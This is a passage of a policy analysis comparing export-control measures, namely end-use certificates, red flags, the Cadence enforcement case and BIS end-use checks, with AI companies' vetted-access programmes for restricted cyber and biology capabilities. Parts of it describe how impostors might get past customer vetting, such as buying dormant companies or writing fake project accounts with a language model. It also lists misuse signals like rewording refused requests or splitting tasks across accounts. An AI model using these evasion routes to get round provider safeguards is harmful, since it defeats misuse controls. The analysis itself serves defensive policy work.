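These measures work best on firms with something to lose. At an established pump maker, a director asked to sign an end-use certificate will probably ask the engineers what the machine is for, and that question alone may stop a careless or dishonest colleague. A shell company in Hong Kong that expects to exist for six months has little to lose by signing a false certificate.

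### A clause against resale to Russia

In December 2023 the EU took a promise from the end-use certificate, not to re-export the goods, and made it a compulsory term of some private contracts. Since 20 March 2024, Article 12g of its main Russia sanctions regulation has required exporters of certain goods to forbid their buyers by contract from re-exporting them to Russia or for use in Russia. The goods include firearms, aircraft parts and the electronic and mechanical components that Russia's weapons industry most needs. Sales to a short list of partner countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt.

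The contract must contain adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority. Under the European Commission's model clause, the buyer also promises to use its best efforts to stop resellers further down the chain from defeating the ban, and to maintain a way of monitoring them. If the buyer breaks the promise, the seller may end the contract and claim a penalty set as a percentage of the price.

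A buyer who lies on a BIS-711 is answerable to the US government, but one who breaks the Russia clause is answerable mainly to its supplier, in a civil court or arbitration. A contractual penalty has the advantage that it can reach a distributor in a country where European prosecutors have no power. But the supplier would have to enforce it, and the supplier has already been paid, may want the next order, and has little chance of learning that a buyer in Bishkek has sent the goods on to Russia. There is little public evidence on how often buyers comply. Adding the clause takes an exporter almost no effort, so its widespread use would be weak evidence that fewer goods reach Russia.

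### Buyers approved in advance

Under individual licensing, a company that buys controlled equipment every week would need a new licence, and perhaps a certificate, each time. BIS created the Validated End User programme for such buyers in 2007, first in China and soon afterwards in India. BIS examines the buyer once, in detail, and exporters may then ship specified items to specified sites of that buyer without individual licences.

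The applicant identifies the items it wants and the sites where it will use them, describes its business and ownership, explains how it will keep the items from going elsewhere, and agrees to visits by US officials. The committee that runs the Entity List decides, and may want to visit first. It looks for a record of purely civil work and compliance with US rules. Approval requires a unanimous vote, and a majority can withdraw it. The Entity List reverses these rules, requiring a majority to add a party and a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single doubtful department can keep a restriction in place under either system.

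Before its first shipment to an approved buyer, an exporter has to obtain a certificate in which the buyer accepts the conditions on use and agrees to on-site reviews. The items must stay with that buyer.

At the end of 2025, BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the programme, according to Miller & Chevalier. They were two chip plants belonging to Samsung and SK Hynix and a former Intel plant in Dalian. BIS did not accuse them of diverting anything, but described their status as a loophole that favoured foreign chipmakers over American ones. It gave about four months' notice and said it would license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. So a buyer can keep every promise and still lose its approval because policy has changed, which is expensive for a firm that has built a production line around that approval.

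In October 2024 BIS extended the programme to data centres, so that an approved operator abroad could receive advanced AI chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to give details of their customers, owners, and physical and network security, and accept on-site reviews and regular reporting. BIS demanded more of them than it does of a chip plant because data centre operators rent their machines to other people. A forbidden user can work on the chips from another country without any chip leaving the data centre, so approving an operator partly means approving how it vets its customers.

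The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then split the category in two, with one kind of approval for firms based in the United States and close allies and another, granted country by country, for everyone else. Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that BIS had still not formally rescinded this unenforced rule, so the data-centre programme's status is uncertain. Another US pre-approval scheme, created the day after the Diffusion Rule, remains in force. It has separate lists of approved chip designers and approved chip packaging and testing firms, each with its own application process.

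### Applying for a restricted model

The ordinary customer of an AI company makes a much weaker commitment than an end-use certificate requires. It accepts a usage policy, promising not to do certain things, but doesn't declare what it will do. In Wassenaar terms this is a negative assurance, and the provider may know the customer only by an email address.

Leading developers now ask for much more before giving customers access to their most hazardous capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is open to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is limited to vetted organisations. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Fable automatically sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models when its safeguards flag them. Teams whose legitimate work is disrupted can apply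 to a verification programme for either security work or the life sciences.

In May 2025 Anthropic was already manually vetting users whom it exempted from some of its filters, checking each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with policy and information security. The numbers stayed small at first. About 200 groups had access to the first Mythos model in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security work with three, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes in unusual detail.

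| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they must show | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Evidence of a real testing practice | Authority to test such systems, and the tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
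| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Red Team Access requires evidence well beyond anything on BIS-711. An established testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence its reviewers can confirm with the issuer, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

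A front company registered last month would fail that test. A patient impostor might buy a dormant company with a suitable registration date, but would still have to find the testers. The evidence establishes competence and a history, which is useful because most impostors have neither. It doesn't establish intent, since a skilled tester who decides to rob a bank still holds the same certificates.

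Anthropic decides most applications itself but reviews those for Specialized Access with the US government. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days. Applicants must attest to security measures, such as replacing access keys at least weekly and, in the two higher tiers, running background checks on staff.

Some of the conditions are enforced automatically, unlike any promise on an end-use certificate. If a customer goes over its limit of 25 or 75 users, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose the special access until the number comes down.

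The restrictions on resale follow the boxes on BIS-711 fairly closely. Approval covers security work on the customer's own systems. Work for clients needs a separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let the client prompt the model directly.

Anthropic gives no expiry date for an approval, but it may review, narrow or withdraw one at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data to help it monitor for misuse.

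OpenAI's programme, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of the Daybreak product line, is closer in legal form to an end-use certificate. Under OpenAI's published terms, the customer warrants that everything on its application is true "in all respects" and agrees to report any material change in writing. Giving a false answer or failing to report a change this way is a material breach of contract. The person who submits the form declares that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge after due inquiry, and that they have authority to sign. Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for approved defensive purposes. The customer must also cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sues over a misuse, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

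That last term could hurt a large company more than many export penalties would, but it is a private remedy. A false statement on BIS-711 may be a crime, but the terms alone do not make a false answer one, although general fraud laws might apply.

OpenAI also has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks, and individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says they need an identity check and a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. A stolen password alone is therefore not enough to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members who don't meet the key requirement fall back to the standard level of access.

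According to OpenAI, approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then switch on the relaxed safeguards. In effect, the user declares which requests are security work, much as an exporter cites a licence on each shipment. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also name someone to oversee the access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Export certificates have no real equivalent to this second requirement, which may be more useful than a signature because it gives an identifiable person inside the institution a reason to watch for misuse.

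### Can anyone certify the use of a general-purpose model?

End-use certificates seem unsuited to ordinary accounts, because nobody can certify a single end use for a model with too many uses to list. An honest law firm signing up for such an account would have to write something like "whatever our staff need", and a provider could not hold it to that. If the firm instead listed forty uses, an employee would soon find another, and the provider would learn to ignore departures from the list. This difficulty explains why usage policies consist of prohibitions.

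This objection is much weaker against the restricted programmes, because their applicants certify a use for one capability that the provider otherwise withholds. When Anthropic released the previous version of Fable in September 2026, it let everyone use the model to find software vulnerabilities. It still diverted requests to build working attacks from those vulnerabilities, run penetration tests or scan compiled programs for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Few customers need these restricted capabilities, and those who do have recognisable jobs.

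The permission for an AI customer can be equally narrow. In September 2026 Anthropic told an approved applicant, in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the account's safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". Approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. An export licence can permit a milling machine to be used only for pump parts, but it can't remove the machine's ability to make other parts.

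How well this works depends on the software that sorts the requests. If it can't tell a penetration test from routine debugging, the provider will either block honest customers or allow more than it intended. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic said its newest cyber safeguards led to about 60 percent fewer interventions per session for users of its coding tool. That figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through. Approved customers can still run into blocks on work that their tier allows. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, written when the company was planning to grant Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks, described making safeguards both strong and precise enough as a major challenge.

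A harder problem is that even a narrow capability has more than one use. The same code can break into a bank's server whether or not the bank has commissioned a test, so "penetration testing" on an application form doesn't distinguish an authorised test from an attack. The difference is whether the server's owner has given permission. Anthropic has in-house and government red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance, but it does not list the targets among the things these teams must supply. A certificate that named the targets would be far more useful, since the provider could then notice an attack on anything else. Testing firms would dislike naming targets, because their clients often don't want outsiders to know what is being tested, and targets change from week to week.

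The limits on use are looser still in biology. The approved uses in OpenAI's terms range from vaccine development to supervised teaching and the assessment of life-science companies, which covers most legitimate work in the field. The terms confine each customer to the activities in its own application, so the real limit is whatever the applicant wrote and the reviewer accepted. An application for "vaccine research" would permit far more than one for "stability testing of one licensed influenza vaccine".

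OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the extra identification and use-case information for its security programme to prevent all misuse, and that these measures work alongside its other safeguards. The weakest point is probably the lowest tier. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a passport, perhaps a selfie, and an account of the work, and the company aims to decide within two days. A reviewer can confirm the passport in that time, but the account of the work is much harder to confirm when the applicant has no employer to call.

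## Red flags and the seller's duty to ask questions

An exporter who can't confirm a buyer's account of an order can still notice facts that don't fit it. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that wants several sophisticated lasers. Such facts are red flags, and an exporter who sees one has to ask about it before shipping. That duty rests on an unusually broad legal definition of knowledge, under which a company can "know" something that nobody there confirmed.

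### What counts as knowledge

Several rules in the EAR, including the catch-all rule, apply only to an exporter who knows certain facts. Another of these rules forbids anyone to go ahead with a sale if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

The definition of knowledge in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its 2024 guidance on diversion. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning more. Suppose a sales manager thinks a distributor will very probably send a shipment on to a missile factory, and decides not to ask. His silence is evidence against him under the EAR, though it would protect him if the law required actual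 knowledge.

The EAR don't specify how likely something must be to count as a "high probability." In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed to replace the phrase with "more likely than not" and to ask what a reasonable person in the exporter's position would conclude. BIS argued that this would change little because, in its experience, companies already treated anything more likely than not as highly probable. That is debatable, since few people would call a 55 percent chance a high probability. BIS did not adopt the change, so the definition still has the old wording.

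The same proposal offered exporters a safe harbour, under which they would have reported red flags to BIS before shipping and explained how they had resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. If it agreed that the flags were resolved, an exporter that had disclosed all the relevant facts would have been safe from enforcement over them. Without that protection, an exporter who decides that a red flag has an innocent explanation bears the risk of being wrong.

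### From noticing to refusing

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, published in full as *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the exporter first looks for anything abnormal in the sale. If it finds a red flag, it inquires about the end use, the end user or the destination.

BIS then warns exporters not to "self-blind". A company may not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the product is for. Such a policy gives the company no protection, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. Exporters have no duty to inquire until they see a red flag, so without this warning they would be safest knowing as little as possible about their customers.

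An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. BIS therefore wants firms to have a way to pass such information to a senior person who can evaluate it. For example, a field technician who notices soldiers at the gate of a pump factory may not realise that this matters to the export compliance staff, who may never speak to field technicians.

After the inquiry, the exporter reviews all the information again and decides whether the answers explain the flag. It may ship if they do, but if it ships without an explanation, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" in the legal sense. An exporter who still has doubts should either drop the sale or send BIS all the relevant information, normally as a licence application, and wait.

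BIS says that this guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. An exporter that skips a step and ships to an honest buyer has probably broken no rule. But if the goods are diverted, investigators will ask why the exporter skipped the step.

### What the published flags reveal

BIS drew up the original list of a dozen red flags in the mid-1980s. The list had grown to 19 by late 2024, and that December BIS added eight more, mostly about chip-making. Two additions in 2025 brought the total to 29, but neither has much effect at present. One belongs to the suspended Affiliates Rule. The other is for cloud firms that help train controlled AI models. It depends on a control-list entry for model weights that BIS removed in November 2026, when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

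Some of the flags concern who the buyer is. The oldest of these is a customer with little or no business background. Two flags added in 2024 are meant to catch a listed firm that has come back under another name. One is a new customer that shares managers or lead engineers with a listed firm. The other is a new customer that requests something the supplier had designed for a firm that has since been listed.

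A larger group of red flags concerns whether the product fits the buyer or the destination. Examples include the bakery's lasers, an order to ship chip-making equipment to a country without an electronics industry, and a buyer who wants a product without understanding what it can do. The quantity ordered can also be suspicious, for example when someone orders enough parts to service a hundred military vehicles in a country that has two.

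Only one of the 29 flags is about payment. It describes a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item when the terms of sale call for financing. Several concern shipping, including vague delivery dates, an abnormal route, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and packaging that doesn't suit the stated shipping method. Others describe the customer's behaviour, such as reluctance to discuss the end use, evasive answers about re-export, or refusal of routine installation.

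The newer list also covers what happens after delivery. A supplier should be suspicious if someone asks it to service a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use. Another red flag is a bridge or tunnel connecting an ordinary chip plant to an advanced one. BIS treats the two buildings as a single facility unless it has issued an opinion that the connected plant isn't advanced.

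This list is public, so the buyers it describes can read it too. A competent front company will accept the financing and know the product's specifications. Some flags are still hard to avoid; for example, a buyer who agrees to installation has to let the supplier's technician into the building.

### A doubtful order

Suppose the Ohio manufacturer also sells a simple three-axis mill that isn't on any control list, so it can normally ship one without a licence. Whether it needs a licence for a particular buyer depends on what the manufacturer knows. A company that registered two years ago and says it makes irrigation valves orders two of the mills. It declines installation and training, and gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final delivery address.

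Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. How suspicious they are together depends on how much more often front companies show them than honest buyers do. Suppose, using invented figures, that one new customer in 200 is a front company, and that fronts are three times as likely as honest buyers to be this young, four times as likely to decline installation and five times as likely to give a forwarder's address. The odds that the buyer is a front start at 1 to 199. Multiplying by 3, 4 and 5 raises them to 60 to 199, a probability of about 23 percent. That is probably too high, because the flags tend to occur together among honest buyers as well. For example, a young company is more likely than an old one to have no premises ready.

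At least three in four buyers who raise three red flags would still be honest, so the flags justify asking questions but are a poor reason to refuse the order.

The manufacturer asks who will install the mills and where. The buyer replies that its foreman ran the same model at his last job, and that the forwarder will store the machines until the lease on a workshop begins. The manufacturer can check much of this by looking for the foreman in its own training records, asking for the workshop's address and requesting a drawing of the valve. If the answers pass these checks, and honest buyers are ten times as likely as fronts to give answers that pass, the probability that the buyer is a front falls to about 3 percent and the manufacturer can ship.

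Now suppose the workshop's address is a fourth-floor serviced office, which couldn't hold a machine weighing several tonnes. If a front company is 20 times as likely as an honest buyer to give such an address, the probability that the buyer is a front rises to 86 percent, which anyone would call high. The address may be a typing error, so it would be sensible for the manufacturer to ask once more. If the buyer can't explain it, the manufacturer has to turn down the order or apply for a licence, which would make an honest buyer wait about two months because of a typing error.

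The buyer may also have asked the manufacturer's salesman at a trade fair about machining maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuge rotors and in ordinary tooling. If the salesman keeps this to himself because he wants the commission, his colleagues will judge the order without knowing about it, but BIS can still treat the company as having known.

### Fifty-six sales to an address that didn't exist

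Cadence, the chip-design company that sold to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, had far more warning than this. The US Commerce Department added the university to its Entity List in February 2015. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling and lending equipment to the alias, Central South CAD Center, until September 2020, in 56 transactions worth about $45 million.

BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes the warning signs available to Cadence's staff. The customer database listed an address at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. A few months after the listing, an employee emailed colleagues to be careful what they called the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive". Sales staff wrote letters inviting the customer's engineers to training abroad and stating that the university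 would pay their expenses. Technicians worked on the equipment at the campus, which one of them described as a "military based campus".

In April 2020 a credit manager in the parent company's finance department reported that there was "literally nothing" about the customer in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A vice president suggested relying on the customer's payment history instead. After that discussion, Cadence exported another $15.6 million worth of goods to the customer.

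Salespeople, technicians and accountants each knew some of these facts, but apparently nobody who could have stopped the sales had seen them together. Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, after a rule change led them to tighten their checks, and froze the account. The company then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer".

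BIS set the penalty at $95,312,000, roughly twice the value of the sales. It suspended half until Cadence paid a criminal penalty, which would then count towards the total. Apart from a $5.8 million settlement in August 2024, this was the first significant corporate settlement to rest expressly on the full definition of knowledge, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*. Under that definition, BIS did not have to prove that Cadence actually knew who its customer was.

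In January 2019 Cadence asked the customer for a letter of assurance that there was no prohibited end use or end user. Hughes Hubbard concluded from the case that such letters cannot overcome red flags unless the exporter also investigates.

Smaller exporters also face penalties for ignoring red flags. BIS (2024) announced a $180,000 penalty against the Indium Corporation, which had sent about $96,500 worth of solder to Russia without the necessary licences and had failed to deal properly with red flags. The company's cooperation significantly reduced the penalty.

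Part of the Cadence case is closer to hosted software. Gaps in Cadence's systems let three listed firms, including Huawei, keep downloading its programs after it had ended their accounts. BIS charged the downloads as illegal exports, even though the firms could not use most of them because Cadence had withheld the licence keys.

### Warnings from officials

A seller sees only its own side of a sale. The best evidence that a distributor is diverting goods may be in another country's customs records or in an intelligence file. BIS shares some of this evidence in letters to individual companies.

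The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began sending companies "supplier list" letters in March 2024, using names taken from commercial trade data. A company may receive a letter even if it has never dealt with any of the firms named. Exporters don't always have to wait for a letter, because the Trade Integrity Project, a British initiative, publishes a free list of firms that since 2023 have sent Russia the goods it particularly wants for its weapons programmes. BIS strongly encourages exporters of these 50 types of goods to check the list.

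In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company to watch for a particular party, or for anyone inquiring about a particular item. If such an inquiry arrives, the company should refuse the order, or at least suspend it, and call its local enforcement office. BIS then learns that someone is seeking the item, even if the buyer used a name unknown to officials. A company that cooperates earns credit in any later enforcement case, even an unrelated one.

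BIS considers a "red flag" letter about an existing customer to be notice of a high probability of a violation, so receiving one gives the company knowledge of that risk. To keep selling without a licence, the company needs positive evidence that the customer has stopped diverting goods, and it should keep detailed records of how it checked. Unlike an "is informed" letter, a red flag letter leaves the decision to the seller.

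### Chips and rented computing power

In May 2025 BIS applied the same method to advanced AI chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 red flags, separate from the standing list of 29. Some are updated versions of old ones, such as a buyer who wants many chips delivered to a home address, or a company whose English website differs suspiciously from the version in its own language.

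Other red flags concern the product's physical demands. A data centre should be able to confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers it is ordering. BIS also recommends that suppliers visit the site or use independent auditors, and apply more scrutiny to data centres with capacity for more than 10 megawatts of these servers. These physical checks are probably the strongest part of the guidance, because a front company would find it much harder to fake an electricity supply of that size than to rent an office.

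The flags based on dates are much weaker. BIS is suspicious of a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the American restrictions began. That describes every honest AI company founded since then, as well as many diverters.

The guidance also covers customers who rent computing power to others, a business that BIS calls infrastructure as a service. It is a red flag if such a customer can't affirm that its own users are not headquartered in China. BIS suggests that the exporter ask for a written statement that the customer isn't providing chips to train AI models for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The exporter is again relying on a signed statement, and the customer may not know whether it is true unless it has checked who its own users are.

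Under the 2025 guidance, the exporter may need a licence if it knows that the trained model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement still depends on what the exporter knows, but it only has to know that a data centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in the countries concerned. An exporter can find out where a company is headquartered more easily than whether a model has a military purpose, though a customer can hide its headquarters too.

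### Red flags for a hosted model

The arithmetic used for the irrigation company's order also shows which flags would help an AI provider. Suppose that 60 percent of abusive accounts use a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location, and so do 30 percent of ordinary ones. Using a VPN then doubles the odds that an account is abusive. If one account in 10,000 is abusive overall, about one in 5,000 VPN accounts is, so almost everyone questioned for using a VPN would be an honest customer. The table compares the main export flags with their nearest equivalents for a hosted model and adds some that have no export counterpart.

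| Export red flag | Equivalent for a hosted model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| The product doesn't fit the buyer's business | Usage doesn't fit the stated purpose | Well, if the customer has stated one |
| The quantity far exceeds the buyer's needs | Usage far exceeds what the stated team could need | Fairly well, though automated agents make heavy use normal |
| A new customer shares managers with a listed firm or takes over its order | A new account resumes the work of a closed one | Well, because the provider can compare the two accounts |
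| A freight forwarder is the final destination | The customer passes on requests from people the provider can't see | Well |
| The buyer is reluctant to explain the end use | The customer refuses to answer a review | Well for organisations, less so for individuals |
| The buyer has little or no business background | The account is new and has no company behind it | Poorly, since this describes most ordinary users |
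| The buyer offers cash when the terms call for financing | The customer pays with a prepaid card | Poorly, since ordinary users also pay at once by card |
| The shipping route is abnormal | A VPN masks the customer's location | Poorly, unless it contradicts other details |
| The buyer doesn't understand the product | The customer asks a beginner's questions | Poorly, except in programmes for experts |
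| The buyer declines installation | None | Not at all |
| None | The customer keeps rewording a refused request | New |
| None | Several accounts each send part of one task | New |
| None | Usage changes abruptly soon after approval | New |

The red flags that carry over best to AI are mismatches between what a customer does and what it said earlier. They are therefore most useful in the restricted programmes, whose applicants have described their work. If a hospital's security team approved for defensive work starts probing a foreign bank's systems, the provider has a clear reason to ask why. An ordinary subscriber has declared no purpose, so the provider has nothing to compare their usage against.

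The new flags come from the provider's ongoing record of use, and software has to find most of them. They are also ambiguous, because a novelist and a poisoner will both reword a request several times if the model refuses to describe a poisoning.

Investigating a red flag may be harder than noticing it. The Ohio manufacturer could ask for an address and a drawing and then check them, but an AI provider's customer can use a language model to write a fluent account of a fictitious research project in seconds. The provider should therefore ask for something it can confirm with a third party, such as the name of a client who authorised a security test. An individual with no employer or client may have nothing like this to provide.

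### Does an AI provider have to ask?

American export rules give AI providers no explicit general duty to look into red flags. Like the Entity List, the EAR's knowledge rules mostly restrict exports, re-exports and transfers, so they may not cover hosted access. A company that rents out advanced chips must now sometimes investigate who owns its customers, but the guidance has no equivalent list for a company that sells a model's answers from the same chips.

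There is at least one narrower route to liability, because some of the catch-all rules cover services by Americans as well as shipments. BIS warned in 2025 that Americans may need a licence to provide "any 'support'", or perform any contract or service, if they know that it may assist in training AI models for companies based in China or the other embargoed countries and that the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American provider whose model was helping such a developer write its training code could plausibly fall under this rule. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the provider would be unwise to ignore signs of such use. The rule does not cover ordinary cybercrime, which is a large part of what providers worry about.

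It is also unclear what a provider "knows" in this sense. Its servers may hold millions of conversations that no employee has read. The company has hardly consciously disregarded what is in them, or wilfully avoided finding out, when nobody could read them all. That argument would be much weaker if the provider's software had flagged a conversation as suspicious and staff had left the alert unopened for a month. Some business customers have good confidentiality reasons for wanting a provider to keep no record of their requests. But a provider that offered this in order to avoid learning about misuse would be doing what BIS tells exporters not to do.

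The abandoned 2004 proposal included a sensible way to decide how much a seller should ask. BIS would have expected a more thorough inquiry from a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment to an industry it knows well than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. By that standard, an AI provider would need to investigate someone who uses a chatbot for homework only lightly, but a firm with special permission to write attack code much more thoroughly.

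Providers also lack a published counterpart to BIS's warning letters. US officials help review applications for Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access and can object to an applicant, but that role doesn't give them a regular way to warn the company about someone who already has an ordinary account. Officials may pass on names informally, but outsiders can't tell how often, or whether smaller providers hear anything.

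A Project Guardian request would be easy to adapt. Officials could name a party or describe a type of customer request, and ask the provider to suspend any matching account and call them. An exporter has to wait for an order to arrive, whereas a provider could search its existing accounts the day it received the request. The provider would need rules about whose conversations it may search at an official's request, and a way for customers to contest a suspension when the official has identified the wrong person.

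## Government inspections after delivery

An exporter can question a buyer thoroughly and still not know what happens to the goods after delivery, but the government can send someone to look. In an end-use check, a US official visits a party to the sale, either before BIS decides on a license (a pre-license check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification).

### From a shipping record to the factory floor

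Before a visit, BIS's export compliance specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for sales that look likely to be diverted, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). They may pick goods whether or not they needed a licence. In the case of the Ohio milling machine, a specialist might notice that the distributor has never handled a five-axis mill before, or that the distributor's country has recently begun re-exporting a lot of machine tools. Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist asks the manufacturer for the licence, the invoice, the shipping papers and perhaps a photograph of the machine. BIS doesn't require these documents, but an officer without them has little to compare the machine with.

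The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date through the embassy. BIS has no right to enter a factory in another country, so it needs consent from the buyer and usually from the host government. This process gives a buyer with something to hide some warning.

Under a 2004 understanding between the United States and China, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials come along, so the ministry can delay a check by not setting a date. Under a policy BIS introduced in October 2022, if a government's obstruction holds up a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it starts the process for the Entity List. BIS selected 62 shipments to China and Hong Kong for verification in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023, according to the U.S.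 Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The threat of listing probably contributed to the increase, although China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in the winter of 2022–23.

At the pump factory, the officer would compare the machine's serial number with the one on the invoice, ask to see the machine cutting something, and check the order book for parts that don't belong in a pump. A pre-license check happens before the machine is delivered, so the officer has to judge whether the factory exists and has work for such a machine. BIS may send the officer to the distributor or freight forwarder instead of the factory, but GAO points out that visiting a freight forwarder might show only that it hands goods on properly, not where they end up.

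### Favorable, unfavorable or unverified

After the visit, the officer writes a report and recommends a rating, which a supervisor confirms or changes. A favorable rating means the buyer is using the item as the licence and the rules allow. An unfavorable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as a missing machine or a forbidden use. The rating is unverified if the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find its office.

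A favorable rating requires no further action. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist must put the company on an internal watch list, so that officials look more closely at any later licence application that names it. An unfavorable rating also calls for an investigative lead, the first step towards a possible case. For an unverified rating, the specialist may nominate the company for the public Unverified List.

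The Unverified List is milder than the Entity List. An exporter can't use licence exceptions to supply a company on it. Before sending the company goods that need no licence, the exporter must get a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks. A company can get off the list by letting BIS verify it, so listing is partly a way to pressure companies to allow checks. It puts little pressure on a shell company, which can buy under another name.

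### A few officers for the whole world

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from the just over 1,440 in 60 countries it reported for calendar year 2024. Nearly all of the 2025 checks took place after the goods had arrived. Only 54 were pre-license checks, or about one for every 560 license applications that BIS handles in a year.

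BIS export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. GAO counted 11 such positions in October 2024. If that number had stayed the same, each officer would have averaged almost 150 checks in the year, or about three a week. The officers also brief foreign companies and build relationships with the host government. Congress has since given BIS money to hire more officers.

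The 11 positions left most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere uncovered. BIS can send a team of special agents from the United States for about two weeks, but these trips generally happen only between May and September. The teams seldom do pre-license checks because officials are supposed to carry those out within 14 days of the request. The limit for a post-shipment verification is 60 days.

When neither an officer nor a team is available, BIS asks a diplomat to do the check. GAO studied these checks for firearms, which BIS also licenses. Commerce Department trade officers, whose main job is to promote American exports, carried out 14 of the firearms checks between 2021 and 2023. In 11 of these, an officer who did or helped with the check was also responsible for recruiting local businesses to attend an American gun trade show. In two cases, the officer signed the buyer up for the show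 while completing the check on that buyer. These officers had an obvious reason to be lenient, though GAO did not find that they had been.

### Two audits of the files

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General published the first of two audits in May 2026. It covers checks related to Russia and Belarus that BIS made in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS was already refusing licences for high-risk goods to both countries, so its specialists concentrated on goods that might reach them through other countries. The auditors identified 676 such checks. They examined all 132 rated unfavorable or unverified and 25 of those rated favorable, and interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the shipments.

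The specialists had no common method for choosing which shipments to check. A BIS document defines which sales are high-risk, but most of the eight didn't mention using it and one didn't know about it. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. They worked largely by hand, with spreadsheets and millions of lines of shipping data, and a senior BIS official compared the job to finding a needle in a haystack. They kept no record of why they had picked one shipment over another.

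In 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined, the specialists had not put the supporting documents into BIS's case system. They provided more documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's report. The auditors had picked mostly problem cases, so the proportion may differ among the hundreds of favorable checks they didn't examine. The result is still awkward, because problem cases are the ones where BIS would most need the evidence later.

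The follow-up was also inconsistent. Of the 38 unfavorable checks, seven produced no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to an entry on the watch list, and specialists made another 19 entries only after the auditors asked about them. One company's entry came 706 days after BIS closed the check. Only eight of the 94 checks led BIS to put a company on the Unverified List. BIS left off one company even though the officer had recommended listing it. That company had not answered the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be receiving the goods.

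BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that staff would rush visits to meet a target. That is a reasonable worry about quotas, but the auditors had asked for an assessment of how many checks would be enough, and BIS already sets yearly targets for its checks.

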